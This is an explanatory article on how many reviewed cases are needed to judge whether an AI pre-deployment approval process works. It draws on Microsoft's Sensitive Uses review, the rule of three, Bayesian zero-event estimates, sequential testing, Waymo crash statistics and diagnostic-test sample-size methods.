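# How many reviewed cases it takes to tell whether an AI approval process works

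## What an approval process decides and what it would mean for it to work

An approval process for AI, also called a gate, is a review that an AI system, or a new use of one, must pass before anyone deploys it. A team submits a description of what it wants to release. Reviewers examine the submission, sometimes run tests, and then approve the release, ask for changes or reject it. A case is one submission and the decision on it. Companies run such reviews on their own products, and governments increasingly ask for them. The reviews are similar to those that medicines regulators carry out on new drugs and ethics committees carry out on experiments on people.

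Most cases that reach an approval process are probably harmless. The process exists to catch the few that aren't, which makes it hard to judge by how often it is right. If one case in a hundred is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will be right 99% of the time.

### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI runs a gate called the Sensitive Uses review. In Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the company lists three triggers. A team has to send in its case if foreseeable use or misuse of the system could:

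- seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities (for example, software that decides who gets healthcare first)
- cause significant physical or psychological injury (safety alerts in a factory)
- restrict people's human rights (computer vision in public places, where it could limit the right to assemble)

Some deployments are blocked before any reviewer sees them. Microsoft keeps a list of restricted uses. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary disclosure, defines these as uses with specific limits on development or deployment. The company's 2026 rules for deploying other firms' AI applications prohibit any deployment in a restricted category.

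Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes an older version of the company's approval process. An employee submitted the proposed use through a central intake tool. A "Responsible AI Champ", working with the Office of Responsible AI and the team involved, gathered the facts and looked for a past case that already settled the matter. The champ took the case to a working group only if there was no such precedent or if it needed more expertise. Using precedent is sensible, but reviewers can then repeat one wrong decision in every similar case that follows, so 450 cases provide fewer than 450 independent tests of their judgement.

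More recently, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, a standing team with backgrounds in engineering, security, law and social science handles the cases, and a panel of specialists elsewhere in the company helps with complex ones. The review ends with requirements for the product team, which are often stricter than Microsoft's general rules.

So the usual result seems to be approval with required changes. One of Microsoft's examples is Smart Impression, a feature that drafts the summary section of a radiology report. The review identified several risks, including drafts that didn't match the radiologist's findings. The product team kept the feature off by default and blocked drafts from entering a patient's record until a radiologist had reviewed them and signed off. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric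 tech*, the company has also refused a request outright, from a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition through body-worn and dashboard cameras.

The team has handled over 1,900 submissions since 2019, roughly a quarter of them (more than 450) between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of these recent cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous features. Nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences. That gives about 28 cases from the year for judging how well the review handles custom medical systems.

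Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the same twelve months. In this process, employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and software then routes them to the requirements for its risk level. Some products may appear in both counts, so adding the counts together could count those products twice.

Microsoft does not publish how many cases it refused, how many went ahead only after changes, or how many reviewed cases later caused harm. Without those numbers, the figure of 450 measures only how busy the reviewers are. The closest thing to an outcome figure comes from the Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates reported problems. It received over 11,000 submissions in 2025 and escalated more than 600 to full AI safety or security investigations. But Microsoft does not separate submissions about products that passed the Sensitive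 Uses review from those about products that did not go through it.

Other approval processes are at least as opaque. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare explained in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The Information reported the next month, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose details.

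OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers the safeguards at each stage. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) also argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The cases here are whole models, so there are presumably far fewer than 450 a year.

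Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system must undergo a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, before it can be put on the market. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider does this check itself.

### Four possible results

Suppose we knew for certain whether each case would have caused harm if it had gone ahead exactly as submitted. Every case would then fall into one of four categories.

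| | Approved | Blocked (or, if harmful, made safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful as submitted | Miss. Visible only if the harm appears and someone traces it to the case | Catch. Looks the same as a false alarm |
| Harmless as submitted | Correct approval. Looks the same as a miss whose harm hasn't appeared yet | False alarm. Looks the same as a catch |

The base rate is the share of submitted cases that are harmful. The catch rate, which statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of harmful cases that the process blocks or makes safe. With $M$ for the number of misses, $C$ for catches, $A$ for correct approvals and $F$ for false alarms:

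$$\text{base rate} = \frac{M + C}{M + C + A + F} \qquad \text{catch rate} = \frac{C}{M + C}$$

An organisation always knows how many cases it approved, $M + A$, and how many it blocked, $C + F$. It cannot work out either formula from these totals. Some misses come to light later, but the ordinary running of the process does not show which blocked cases belong in $C$ and which in $F$.

Microsoft's process produces many requirements, so cases that reviewers change need a separate rule. A harmful case counts as a catch if the changes removed the danger and as a miss if they didn't, no matter how many requirements reviewers imposed. A harmless case counts as a correct approval because it still went ahead, even though the changes took time and money.

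Copilot Cowork is an AI agent that sends emails and manages calendars inside a user's Microsoft 365 account. After the agent's Sensitive Uses review, Microsoft released it with several safeguards, including a requirement to get the user's approval before sending or modifying anything the user hasn't already authorised. The case could belong to any of those three categories, and the published account doesn't show which.

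The table also leaves out cases that nobody submitted. If a team wrongly decides that its product meets none of the triggers, any harm that follows doesn't count towards the base rate or against the reviewers. The missed submission may still be a failure of the company's wider safety programme, and possibly a worse one than a reviewer's mistake.

### What counts as harmful

None of these quantities means anything until someone decides what "harmful" covers. Microsoft's triggers don't define it, because they only pick out systems that could do certain kinds of damage. A factory alert system, for example, needs a review whether or not it would ever injure anyone.

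Smart Impression shows how much the definition of a harmful case matters. Microsoft reports that by the end of the tool's public preview, radiologists accepted half of its drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with at most minor edits. They rewrote more heavily or discarded the rest, which was more than a quarter. Smart Impression may well count as harmful if that means producing drafts that need serious correction, though some of those edits were surely a matter of taste. It may be harmless if a harmful case is one where a patient gets the wrong treatment because a radiologist signed a bad draft, but we can't tell from acceptance rates. Across all the medical tools in the queue, the base rate of harmful cases might be near 100% under the loose definition and near zero under the strict one.

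Anyone who chooses the definition of harm after seeing the results can get nearly any catch rate. A company that wants to show many catches can count every requirement it imposed as a harm prevented. After an embarrassing incident, it can decide that the damage was too slight to count, or that the customer caused it. So the definition has to be written down before anyone sees the results. It has to specify the kind of harm, how severe it must be, how long after release it still counts, and how large a part the system must have played. The unit counted should be the case rather than the incident, because one bad approval can hurt thousands of people.

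People disagree about what counts as a problem even when the criteria are written down. Microsoft publishes a classification of AI vulnerabilities and their severity, yet it labelled 28% of the problems reported in 2025 "not a vulnerability" and another 7.4% "not a safety harm". Microsoft warns that these figures are only directional, but in roughly a third of the reports, someone outside the company thought they had found a problem that didn't count as one under its criteria.

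### 450 cases a year

Suppose a process has a definition of harm and reviews 450 cases a year, about the current volume of the Sensitive Uses review. At a base rate of 1%, reviewers would see an average of 4.5 harmful cases a year. At 0.1%, they would see 0.45, or about one every two years. Both rates are assumptions, because the real one can't be estimated from Microsoft's figures. The 1,900 submissions since 2019 would contain only about 19 harmful cases at the higher rate and about two at the lower.

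Suppose the rate is 1%, and compare good reviewers, who catch 80% of harmful cases, with poor ones, who catch 20%. Let both groups also block 45 harmless cases a year. (The catch rates and the 45 are invented for illustration.)

| Average per year | Good reviewers | Poor reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Catches | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Misses | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| False alarms | 45 | 45 |
| Correct approvals | 400.5 | 400.5 |
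| Total blocked or made safe | 48.6 | 45.9 |
| Total approved | 401.4 | 404.1 |

Only the last two rows are visible when the decisions are made. In those rows, the good and poor reviewers differ by 2.7 cases, which would be lost in the ordinary variation in what teams submit. Yet the poor reviewers let through four times as many harmful cases. A published count of refusals would also help less than one might hope, because a process can refuse many cases and still miss most of the harmful ones. Of the 49 or so cases that the good reviewers stop, fewer than four are harmful.

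### Three meanings of "it works"

People who ask whether an approval process works may want to know whether it catches harmful cases, whether it results in less harm than having no process, or whether it is better than some other process. Each question needs different evidence.

Measuring the catch rate requires a set of cases known to be harmful and the reviewers' decision on each. This can be done without a comparison to another company or to a world without reviews. It is hard, though, to find enough harmful cases and to be sure that they are harmful.

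Whether the process reduces harm depends on what would have happened without it. The good reviewers in the earlier example catch 3.6 harmful cases a year. If the product teams' own testing would have found three of those anyway, the review prevents only 0.6 harmful cases a year, even though its catch rate is still 80%. This is hard to judge for a product like Copilot Cowork. Microsoft 365 already had safety features before Cowork's team added more, and an outsider can't tell which of those additions the team would have made without a review.

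A catch rate can also understate how much harm a process prevents. A sales team that knows Microsoft refused live facial recognition to one police force will probably not submit the same request for another. That may prevent harm, but no catch rate will include it because the request never becomes a case. A review can also cause harm, since blocking a useful medical tool can hurt the patients it would have helped. Measuring the overall effect requires comparing similar products with and without a review, for instance by introducing it in some divisions earlier than in others.

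Comparing two processes is often easier than measuring the catch rate of either. Microsoft recently changed the rules it uses to sort generative AI products by risk level. To find out whether the new rules are better, it could run the same submissions through both sets and study only the ones they classify differently. But this comparison won't reveal harmful products that both sets of rules approve.

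## What a record without harm shows

An organisation that can't sort its cases into the four categories may still have approved hundreds of them with no recorded harm. Surgeons report similar records. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder addressed mainly to them, responded to reports of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. It drew on a 1983 paper in which the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand worked out how high the risk could still be despite such a record.

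### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the harm rate among approved cases, meaning the chance that an approved case goes on to cause a harm that someone records. If the cases are independent, the chance that $n$ of them in a row cause no harm is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a run that clean would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

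When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $np \approx -\ln 0.05 = 2.996$. This gives the rule of three, which says that after $n$ cases without harm, the upper bound on the harm rate is about $3/n$. This estimate is a little too high for short runs (30% instead of 26% after ten cases) but accurate for longer ones.

Suppose 450 cases, a year's volume at Microsoft, all went ahead and none caused harm. The harm rate could still be as high as 0.66%, or an average of three harmful approvals a year. If all 1,900 submissions since 2019 had gone ahead without harm, the rate could still be as high as 0.16%. Both volumes are real, but the outcomes are hypothetical. Lowering that upper limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 approved cases without harm, or 67 years at 450 a year.

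Even these bounds assume that someone would have noticed the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thoroughly the investigators looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. If an organisation would notice only half of the harms its approved systems cause, the bound for 450 cases doubles to 1.3%. The bound is weaker still if some harms haven't had time to appear, or if decisions relied on precedent. If 45 precedents settled all 450 cases, the record is closer to 45 independent cases, for which the bound is 6.4%.

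The bound is also easy to mistake for an estimate. Drug regulators have companies use $3/n$ to assign a frequency to certain side effects that never appeared in trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this can make a side effect look more common than it is. A small trial gives a high bound no matter how safe the drug is.

### Leftover harm and the catch rate

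The rule of three limits the harm left over after the review. That leftover depends both on how many harmful cases teams submit and on how many of them the reviewers catch. With base rate $b$ and catch rate $c$, the chance that any one submission becomes a miss is $b(1-c)$. If every miss leads to a recorded harm within the year, the chance of a clean year with $N$ submissions is

$$\left(1 - b(1-c)\right)^N$$

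For 450 submissions this gives:

| Base rate | Clean year if the gate approves everything | Clean year if it catches 50% | Clean year if it catches 90% | Odds in favour of the 90% gate over the useless one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 64% | 80% | 96% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.3% | 26% | 51% | 87% | 3.4 to 1 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 10% | 64% | 59 to 1 |

If 0.1% of cases are harmful, a gate that approves everything has a 64% chance of a year without harm. A gate that catches 90% of harmful cases has the same chance if 1% of cases are harmful. Both gates let through harmful cases at a rate of 0.1% of all cases reviewed, so no analysis of their records could tell them apart.

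The last column is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the clean year is under the good gate than under the useless one. Someone who starts out thinking the two gates equally likely should end up 60% confident in the good gate if the base rate is 0.1%, and 98% confident if it is 1%. The ratio is roughly $e^{Nbc}$, where $Nbc$ is the average number of harmful cases the good gate catches, so a clean record is strong evidence only if there were harmful cases to catch. At the lower base rate, even 1,900 clean cases would favour the good gate by only 5.5 to 1.

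An organisation therefore has to learn the base rate from somewhere else before its clean record can tell it much about its reviewers.

### What to believe when the count is zero

Organisations usually know something before they see the record, and Bayesian statistics has a place for it. The analyst writes down a prior, a probability distribution over the possible harm rates, and updates it with the data. A convenient family of priors is Beta($a$, $b$), where $b$ is now a parameter of the prior rather than the base rate. It works as if the analyst had already seen $a$ harms in $a+b$ cases. After $n$ clean cases, the average estimate of the harm rate becomes

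$$\frac{a}{a+b+n}$$

With no harms, the numerator is $a$ alone, so the estimate is proportional to a number the analyst chose before seeing any data. If ten harms had occurred, the numerator would be $a+10$, and setting $a$ to 1 rather than 0.5 would hardly change the estimate.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback raise this problem in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. They discuss "noninformative" priors, which statisticians use when they want their opinions to have little effect. For 450 clean cases, the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives an average harm rate of 0.22% and a 95% upper bound of 0.66%. Another standard choice, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives 0.11% and about 0.43%. Beta(0, 0), which some statisticians also defend, gives an estimate of zero. Symmetric priors like these also assign a 50% chance, before any cases are reviewed, that more than half of all cases are harmful,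 which hardly anyone would believe.

Winkler and colleagues recommend using what is already known about the risk instead. In one of their examples, a new contrast agent for radiology has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. Under the rule of three, its risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the older agent's known risk of 0.15%. The researchers chose a prior with its average at the older agent's risk and a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. After they included the 167 patients, their upper bound was 0.11%.

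That is one sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure, and it comes from a prior equivalent to data from only 28 patients. The prior is reasonable if the new agent resembles the old one. An AI approval process will rarely have a measured harm rate for a similar enough older product, and a company that chooses its own prior could pick one that makes its product look safer.

Winkler and colleagues also show how a cautious-looking bound can mislead. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affected about one baby in 250,000. Using the rule-of-three bound on the false-positive rate in Bayes' theorem gave a 1.8% chance that Casey had the disorder. The researchers' own average estimate of that rate was lower and gave a 5.3% chance, so the bound had made the danger to the baby look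 smaller.

Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, criticize the rule of three for a different reason. Hospital managers want to compare procedures, and it isn't fair to compare a worst case for one with an observed frequency for the other. The paper's alternative is a single best estimate of $2/(5n)$ after $n$ clean cases, or 0.09% for 450 cases.

In one example from Quigley and colleagues, a hospital had about two serious incidents in 500 feeding tube insertions, a rate of 0.4%. It then changed its procedure and inserted 125 tubes without a known complication. The new formula gives a rate of 0.32%, which Quigley and colleagues read as a reduction in risk. But if the risk were still 0.4%, the hospital would have had a 61% chance of completing 125 insertions without a complication. The formula may give a fair estimate of the new risk, but the result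 is very weak evidence of an improvement. A few months without a known incident after an organisation revises its approval process are similarly weak evidence that the revision helped.

### How much future safety a clean past can support

Safety engineers had this argument decades earlier, over aircraft software. Regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a period of failure-free testing could contribute to showing that. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge and has seen $t_0$ hours without failure, they derived the probability of a further $t$ hours without failure:

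$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

Setting $t = t_0$ gives a probability of one half, so a thousand clean hours give even odds of another thousand, and even odds of a billion clean hours require a billion clean hours of observation first. Much the same is true of an approval process. Under a uniform prior, 450 clean cases give even odds that the next 451 will also be clean.

Prior knowledge can fill the gap, but Littlewood and Strigini show how strong it would have to be. Suppose engineers test a system for 1,000 hours without failure and want to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the engineers would need to have put that chance at 45.8% before the test began, so the test would have raised it by only 4.2 percentage points.

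A developer's track record doesn't help much either. If a method has produced an acceptable system $n$ times out of $n$, an observer who started with a uniform prior should put the chance of success next time at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. For a laboratory that has released ten frontier models without serious harm, that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next release will cause serious harm. This estimate is crude and probably overstates the risk from a careful laboratory, but it also assumes that the eleventh model is like the first ten.

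Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long testing would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in ten billion hours. Seeing one failure would take more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

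Their calculation has an exception for a system that receives one input a month but that testers can run on a new input every tenth of a second. Testing it would take only 16 days. Approval processes also handle few cases, but a panel of people takes far longer than a tenth of a second to decide one. Someone also has to know the right answer for every test input, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking answers can take longer than running the system.

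The limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect. Littlewood and Strigini say this is what they had meant in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), where they object to readers who thought they had claimed a fixed limit. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible since 1993. Doubts then shifted to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that marked the answers was correct. The two researchers still thought their basic message was right.

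### Deciding as the cases come in

An organisation can decide whether its leftover harm rate is acceptable without waiting for a fixed number of cases. But if it runs an ordinary 5% test after every case, chance alone will eventually produce a false alarm. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed during the Second World War, accounts for this repeated checking.

Suppose a harm rate of 0.2% among approved cases is tolerable and 1% is not, and the organisation accepts a 5% chance of error in either direction. It keeps a score that starts at zero. Each harm adds $\ln(0.01/0.002) = 1.609$, because harms are five times as likely at the higher rate. Each clean case adds $\ln(0.99/0.998) = -0.00805$. The organisation stops checking when the score reaches $\ln 19 = 2.944$, which favours the 1% rate, or $-2.944$, which favours 0.2%.

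With no harms, the score reaches the lower limit after 366 cases, about ten months at 450 a year. Two harms add 3.219 to the score, enough to cross the upper limit if both occur within the first 36 cases. After that, crossing it takes at least three harms. A single harm before the score reaches the lower limit offsets 200 clean cases, so the organisation would need 566 clean cases in total to accept the lower rate.

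Even if the true rate is 0.2%, the test has only a 48% chance of accepting that rate after exactly 366 cases, because doing so requires that none of them cause harm. On average, the test would need roughly 550 cases to reach a decision if the true rate is 0.2%, and about 330 if it is 1%. A test with a sample size fixed in advance would need around 900 for the same error rates. The smaller sample is useful, but the test still measures the harm that remains after review, so a gate that approves everything would pass if teams submitted few enough harmful cases.

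*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied the method after the fact to deaths following infant heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary and deaths among the older patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered more than 200 people. The test adjusted for how likely patients were to die anyway. It could have raised an alarm about Bristol once the national heart surgery register for 1991 came out, four years before the end of the period studied. For Shipman, the alarm came in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the death rate used for comparison.

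That twelve-year gap comes entirely from the choice of data and baseline. The earlier date was possible only in theory. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) points out that nobody had collected death rates for individual family doctors at the time. Even an alarm at the end of 1985 would have come after about 64 of the murders.

Monitoring many doctors at once also produces false alarms. Spiegelhalter and Best describe a trial that researchers at Imperial College London ran on records for 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999. Twelve doctors, including Shipman, crossed the alarm threshold. Investigators found that the other eleven had many deaths in care homes, which probably explained their figures. The screen was useful because twelve doctors are few enough to investigate. But punishing every doctor it flagged would have been wrong in eleven of the twelve cases.

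This would probably be harder with an AI approval process. Deaths are easy to count, and Shipman could be compared with thousands of other doctors. A company that reviews its own products has only one process and, usually, no outside figure for how much harm to expect.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars do have such a figure, since governments count human drivers' crashes and estimate the miles they drive. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock used it in *Driving to Safety* to calculate how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reported that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. This follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per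 100 million miles is about 275 million miles.

At the time, no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing test fleets would take tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive enough miles, so test driving alone couldn't establish safety before release.

The miles came much sooner than that. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two comparisons between human crash rates and those of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, the first at 7.1 million miles and a more detailed one at 56.7 million. The total reached 127 million by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car.

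Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those an average human driver would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo published.

| Outcome, to June 2026 | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 180 | 1,020 | 82% |
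| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 440 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

These numbers are enough to settle the comparison for injuries in general and, by now, for serious injuries too. With three serious crashes observed, the 95% confidence interval on Waymo's average extends to about nine, which is so far below 58 that chance can't explain the difference.

The results for individual cities are less certain. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in three of them, meaning it had none, but the strength of that evidence differs greatly among the three.

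| City | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Chance of zero at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0.004% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 2.8% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 15% |

The last two columns are calculated from Waymo's rounded rates. In Los Angeles, Waymo's record of no such crashes is very strong evidence that it has fewer of them than human drivers do. In Atlanta, however, human drivers covering the same distance would have had no such crashes about one time in seven.

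Waymo's record doesn't yet settle whether its cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Its 271 million miles almost match the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. The calculation also uses a national death rate that includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes, so it doesn't report them separately.

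The human benchmark also has weaknesses. People don't report every crash to the police, and Waymo corrects for this only in the any-injury comparison, using a national estimate. If police miss some serious human crashes, the true reduction is larger than 95%. But the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, which raise the human crash rate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance comparison that helps account for car age. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. The comparisons don't cover heavy snow, which the cities in the data rarely get, and analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped.

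The cars also changed while the miles accumulated. Waymo pools many software and hardware versions because separating them would leave too few crashes to compare. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system safety mailing list, accepts that the usual calculation assumes an unchanging system and that this is normally wrong. Its author still finds the calculation useful as a best case, since a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is clearly too optimistic. The post also criticises Kalra and Paddock for ignoring everything known about a car except its mileage. A developer has other reasons for confidence before the first trip, so the driving record matters for how much it adds to them.

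Kalra and Paddock were still right that the miles wouldn't be available before release. Waymo collected most of them by carrying passengers, after judging the cars safe enough through its own approval process. That process relies on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, which Waymo prepares before deployment. The later crash data are good evidence that the versions it approved were safer than human drivers. But millions of miles driven by one approved version count as only one approval decision, and they don't show whether the process would have stopped a dangerous version.

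## How many harmful cases are needed to measure the catch rate

Only harmful cases help measure a process's catch rate, so adding harmless submissions improves only the estimate of its false alarm rate. The calculations below assume that someone can tell which cases were harmful. This is seldom possible for blocked cases, so the results are best-case numbers.

### From harmful cases to reviews

Suppose reviewers catch a share $c$ of harmful cases. The number of harmful cases $H$ needed to measure $c$ to within a margin $L$ on either side, with 95% confidence, is

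$$H = \frac{1.96^2 \, c(1-c)}{L^2}$$

Measuring a 90% catch rate with a margin of 5 percentage points requires $3.84 \times 0.09 / 0.0025 = 138.3$ harmful cases, which rounds up to 139.

Medical researchers have the same problem with a new diagnostic test. Its sensitivity depends only on patients who have the disease, but the researchers have to enrol people before they know who those are. In 1996 Buderer added a correction for this, which Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, turned into a chart that doctors can read with a ruler. The correction is to divide by the prevalence of the disease. For an approval process, that means dividing by the base rate $b$, so the number of reviews is

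$$N = \frac{H}{b}$$

| Catch rate and margin | Harmful cases | Reviews at a 1% base rate | Years at 450 a year | Reviews at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, within 10 points | 35 | 3,500 | 8 | 35,000 |
| 90%, within 5 points | 139 | 13,900 | 31 | 139,000 |
| 90%, within 2.5 points | 554 | 55,400 | 123 | 554,000 |
| 80%, within 5 points | 246 | 24,600 | 55 | 246,000 |

Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of cases needed. A worse process also takes more cases to measure than a better one, because $c(1-c)$ is largest at 50%.

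The formula slightly underestimates the number of cases needed because it assumes the error follows a bell curve, which fits poorly when the catch rate is close to 100%. *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* (Bujang, 2023) uses exact binomial intervals instead. To measure 90% sensitivity to within 5 points, its tables give a sample of 395 people when 40% of them have the disease, which means 158 diseased people rather than 139. For an approval process with a 1% base rate, collecting the 19 extra harmful cases would take about four more years.

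A sample that is large enough overall may still contain too few cases of some kinds. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes a trial of a test for many respiratory infections at once. Its protocol used Buderer's method with an average prevalence of 10%, but some of the infections were rarer than that, so the researchers planned to add stored and artificial samples. Measuring an approval process's catch rates for discrimination, physical injury and surveillance this precisely would take 139 harmful cases of each. Planted cases could make up any shortage.

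Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025) showed the general point with a simulation in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* They kept the number of rare events at 100 while increasing the total sample from 200 to 2,000. The chance of detecting a real difference between the rare events and the rest levelled off well below 100%. They also designed a test that used all the rare events but only a small subset of the others, and it performed nearly as well as one that used all the data. An organisation that wants to know what its misses have in common can therefore compare them with a modest sample of harmless cases.

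### What a handful can show

At a 1% base rate, a process with 450 cases a year gets four or five harmful ones. Suppose it gets five and catches them all. The usual margin-of-error formula then gives a catch rate of 100%, plus or minus zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns about this problem in tests of language models. In its simulations, error bars based on the bell curve were usually too narrow when there were fewer than a few hundred data points. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a standard alternative that still works when every answer is right. For five catches out of five, the Wilson interval runs from 57% to 100%.

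That range is wide, but it rules out a terrible process. Reviewers who catch 20% of harmful cases would catch four or more out of five less than 1% of the time, while reviewers who catch 80% would catch that many 74% of the time. The good and poor reviewers compared earlier blocked almost the same total number of cases, but they would be fairly easy to tell apart after one year if someone could identify the five harmful cases. Very large numbers of cases are needed for finer distinctions between catch rates.

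### Setting a pass mark

An organisation may only want evidence that its catch rate is above some minimum, and may not need to know the rate to within 5 points. If the true catch rate were 90%, the chance of catching $H$ harmful cases in a row would be $0.9^H$, which drops below 5% at 29 cases. This is the reasoning behind the rule of three, applied to misses.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Harmful cases, all caught | Reviews at a 1% base rate | Years at 450 a year |
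|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate above 90% | 29 | 2,900 | 6 |
| Catch rate above 95% | 59 | 5,900 | 13 |
| Catch rate above 99% | 299 | 29,900 | 66 |

Good processes often fail when the pass mark allows no misses. A process that catches 95% of harmful cases has only a 23% chance of catching 29 out of 29, and one that catches 99% would still fail about a quarter of the time.

The organisation can allow some misses if it examines more harmful cases. One miss in 46 cases, or two in 61, supports the same claim that the catch rate is above 90%. To give a process that catches 95% of harmful cases an 80% chance of passing, the test needs about 180 harmful cases, with up to 11 misses allowed. That is more than the 139 needed to measure a 90% catch rate to within 5 points. The 29-case test saves work only if the process is nearly perfect.

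The organisation also has to choose the pass mark and the number of cases beforehand, because if it kept checking the results as cases came in, an inadequate process could eventually pass by luck. It also needs a pass mark for false alarms, since a process that blocks everything has a catch rate of 100%. *A Seamless Design* describes the standard approach in medical studies meant to confirm that a test works. Researchers set minimum values for both sensitivity (the catch rate) and specificity (the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears), and the test has to beat both.

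### Comparing two processes

Telling an 80% catch rate from a 90% one takes about 200 harmful cases for each process. That number gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. If 1% of cases are harmful, each process would have to review about 20,000 cases. Two companies that each review 450 cases a year would need about 44 years.

When comparing two processes, it helps to send the same cases through both, as Microsoft could with its old and new sorting rules. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends paired comparisons for AI evaluations because they cancel out noise that both systems share. A case that is hard for both processes counts against them equally.

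When both processes review the same harmful cases, fewer cases are needed if the processes tend to make the same mistakes. If 12% of harmful cases are caught only by the better process and 2% only by the worse one, about 110 cases are enough, compared with 400 when the cases are split between the two. If their mistakes are unrelated, it takes about 200, which is still half the total.

### A trial of review against no review

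A randomised trial would measure whether review reduces harm, rather than the catch rate. The organisation would assign some cases to review and let the others go ahead without it, then count the harms in each group. Nobody would have to decide whether each blocked case would have been harmful, because the unreviewed group shows how much harm occurs without review.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the size of a similar comparison between two AI models. Detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 trials per group at 80% power. The same arithmetic applies to approval decisions:

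| Harm rate without review | Harm rate with review | Cases per group | Expected harms, without and with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 1,460 | 15 and 3 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,670 | 47 and 23 |
| 1% | 0.75% | 21,800 | 218 and 163 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 | 47 and 24 |

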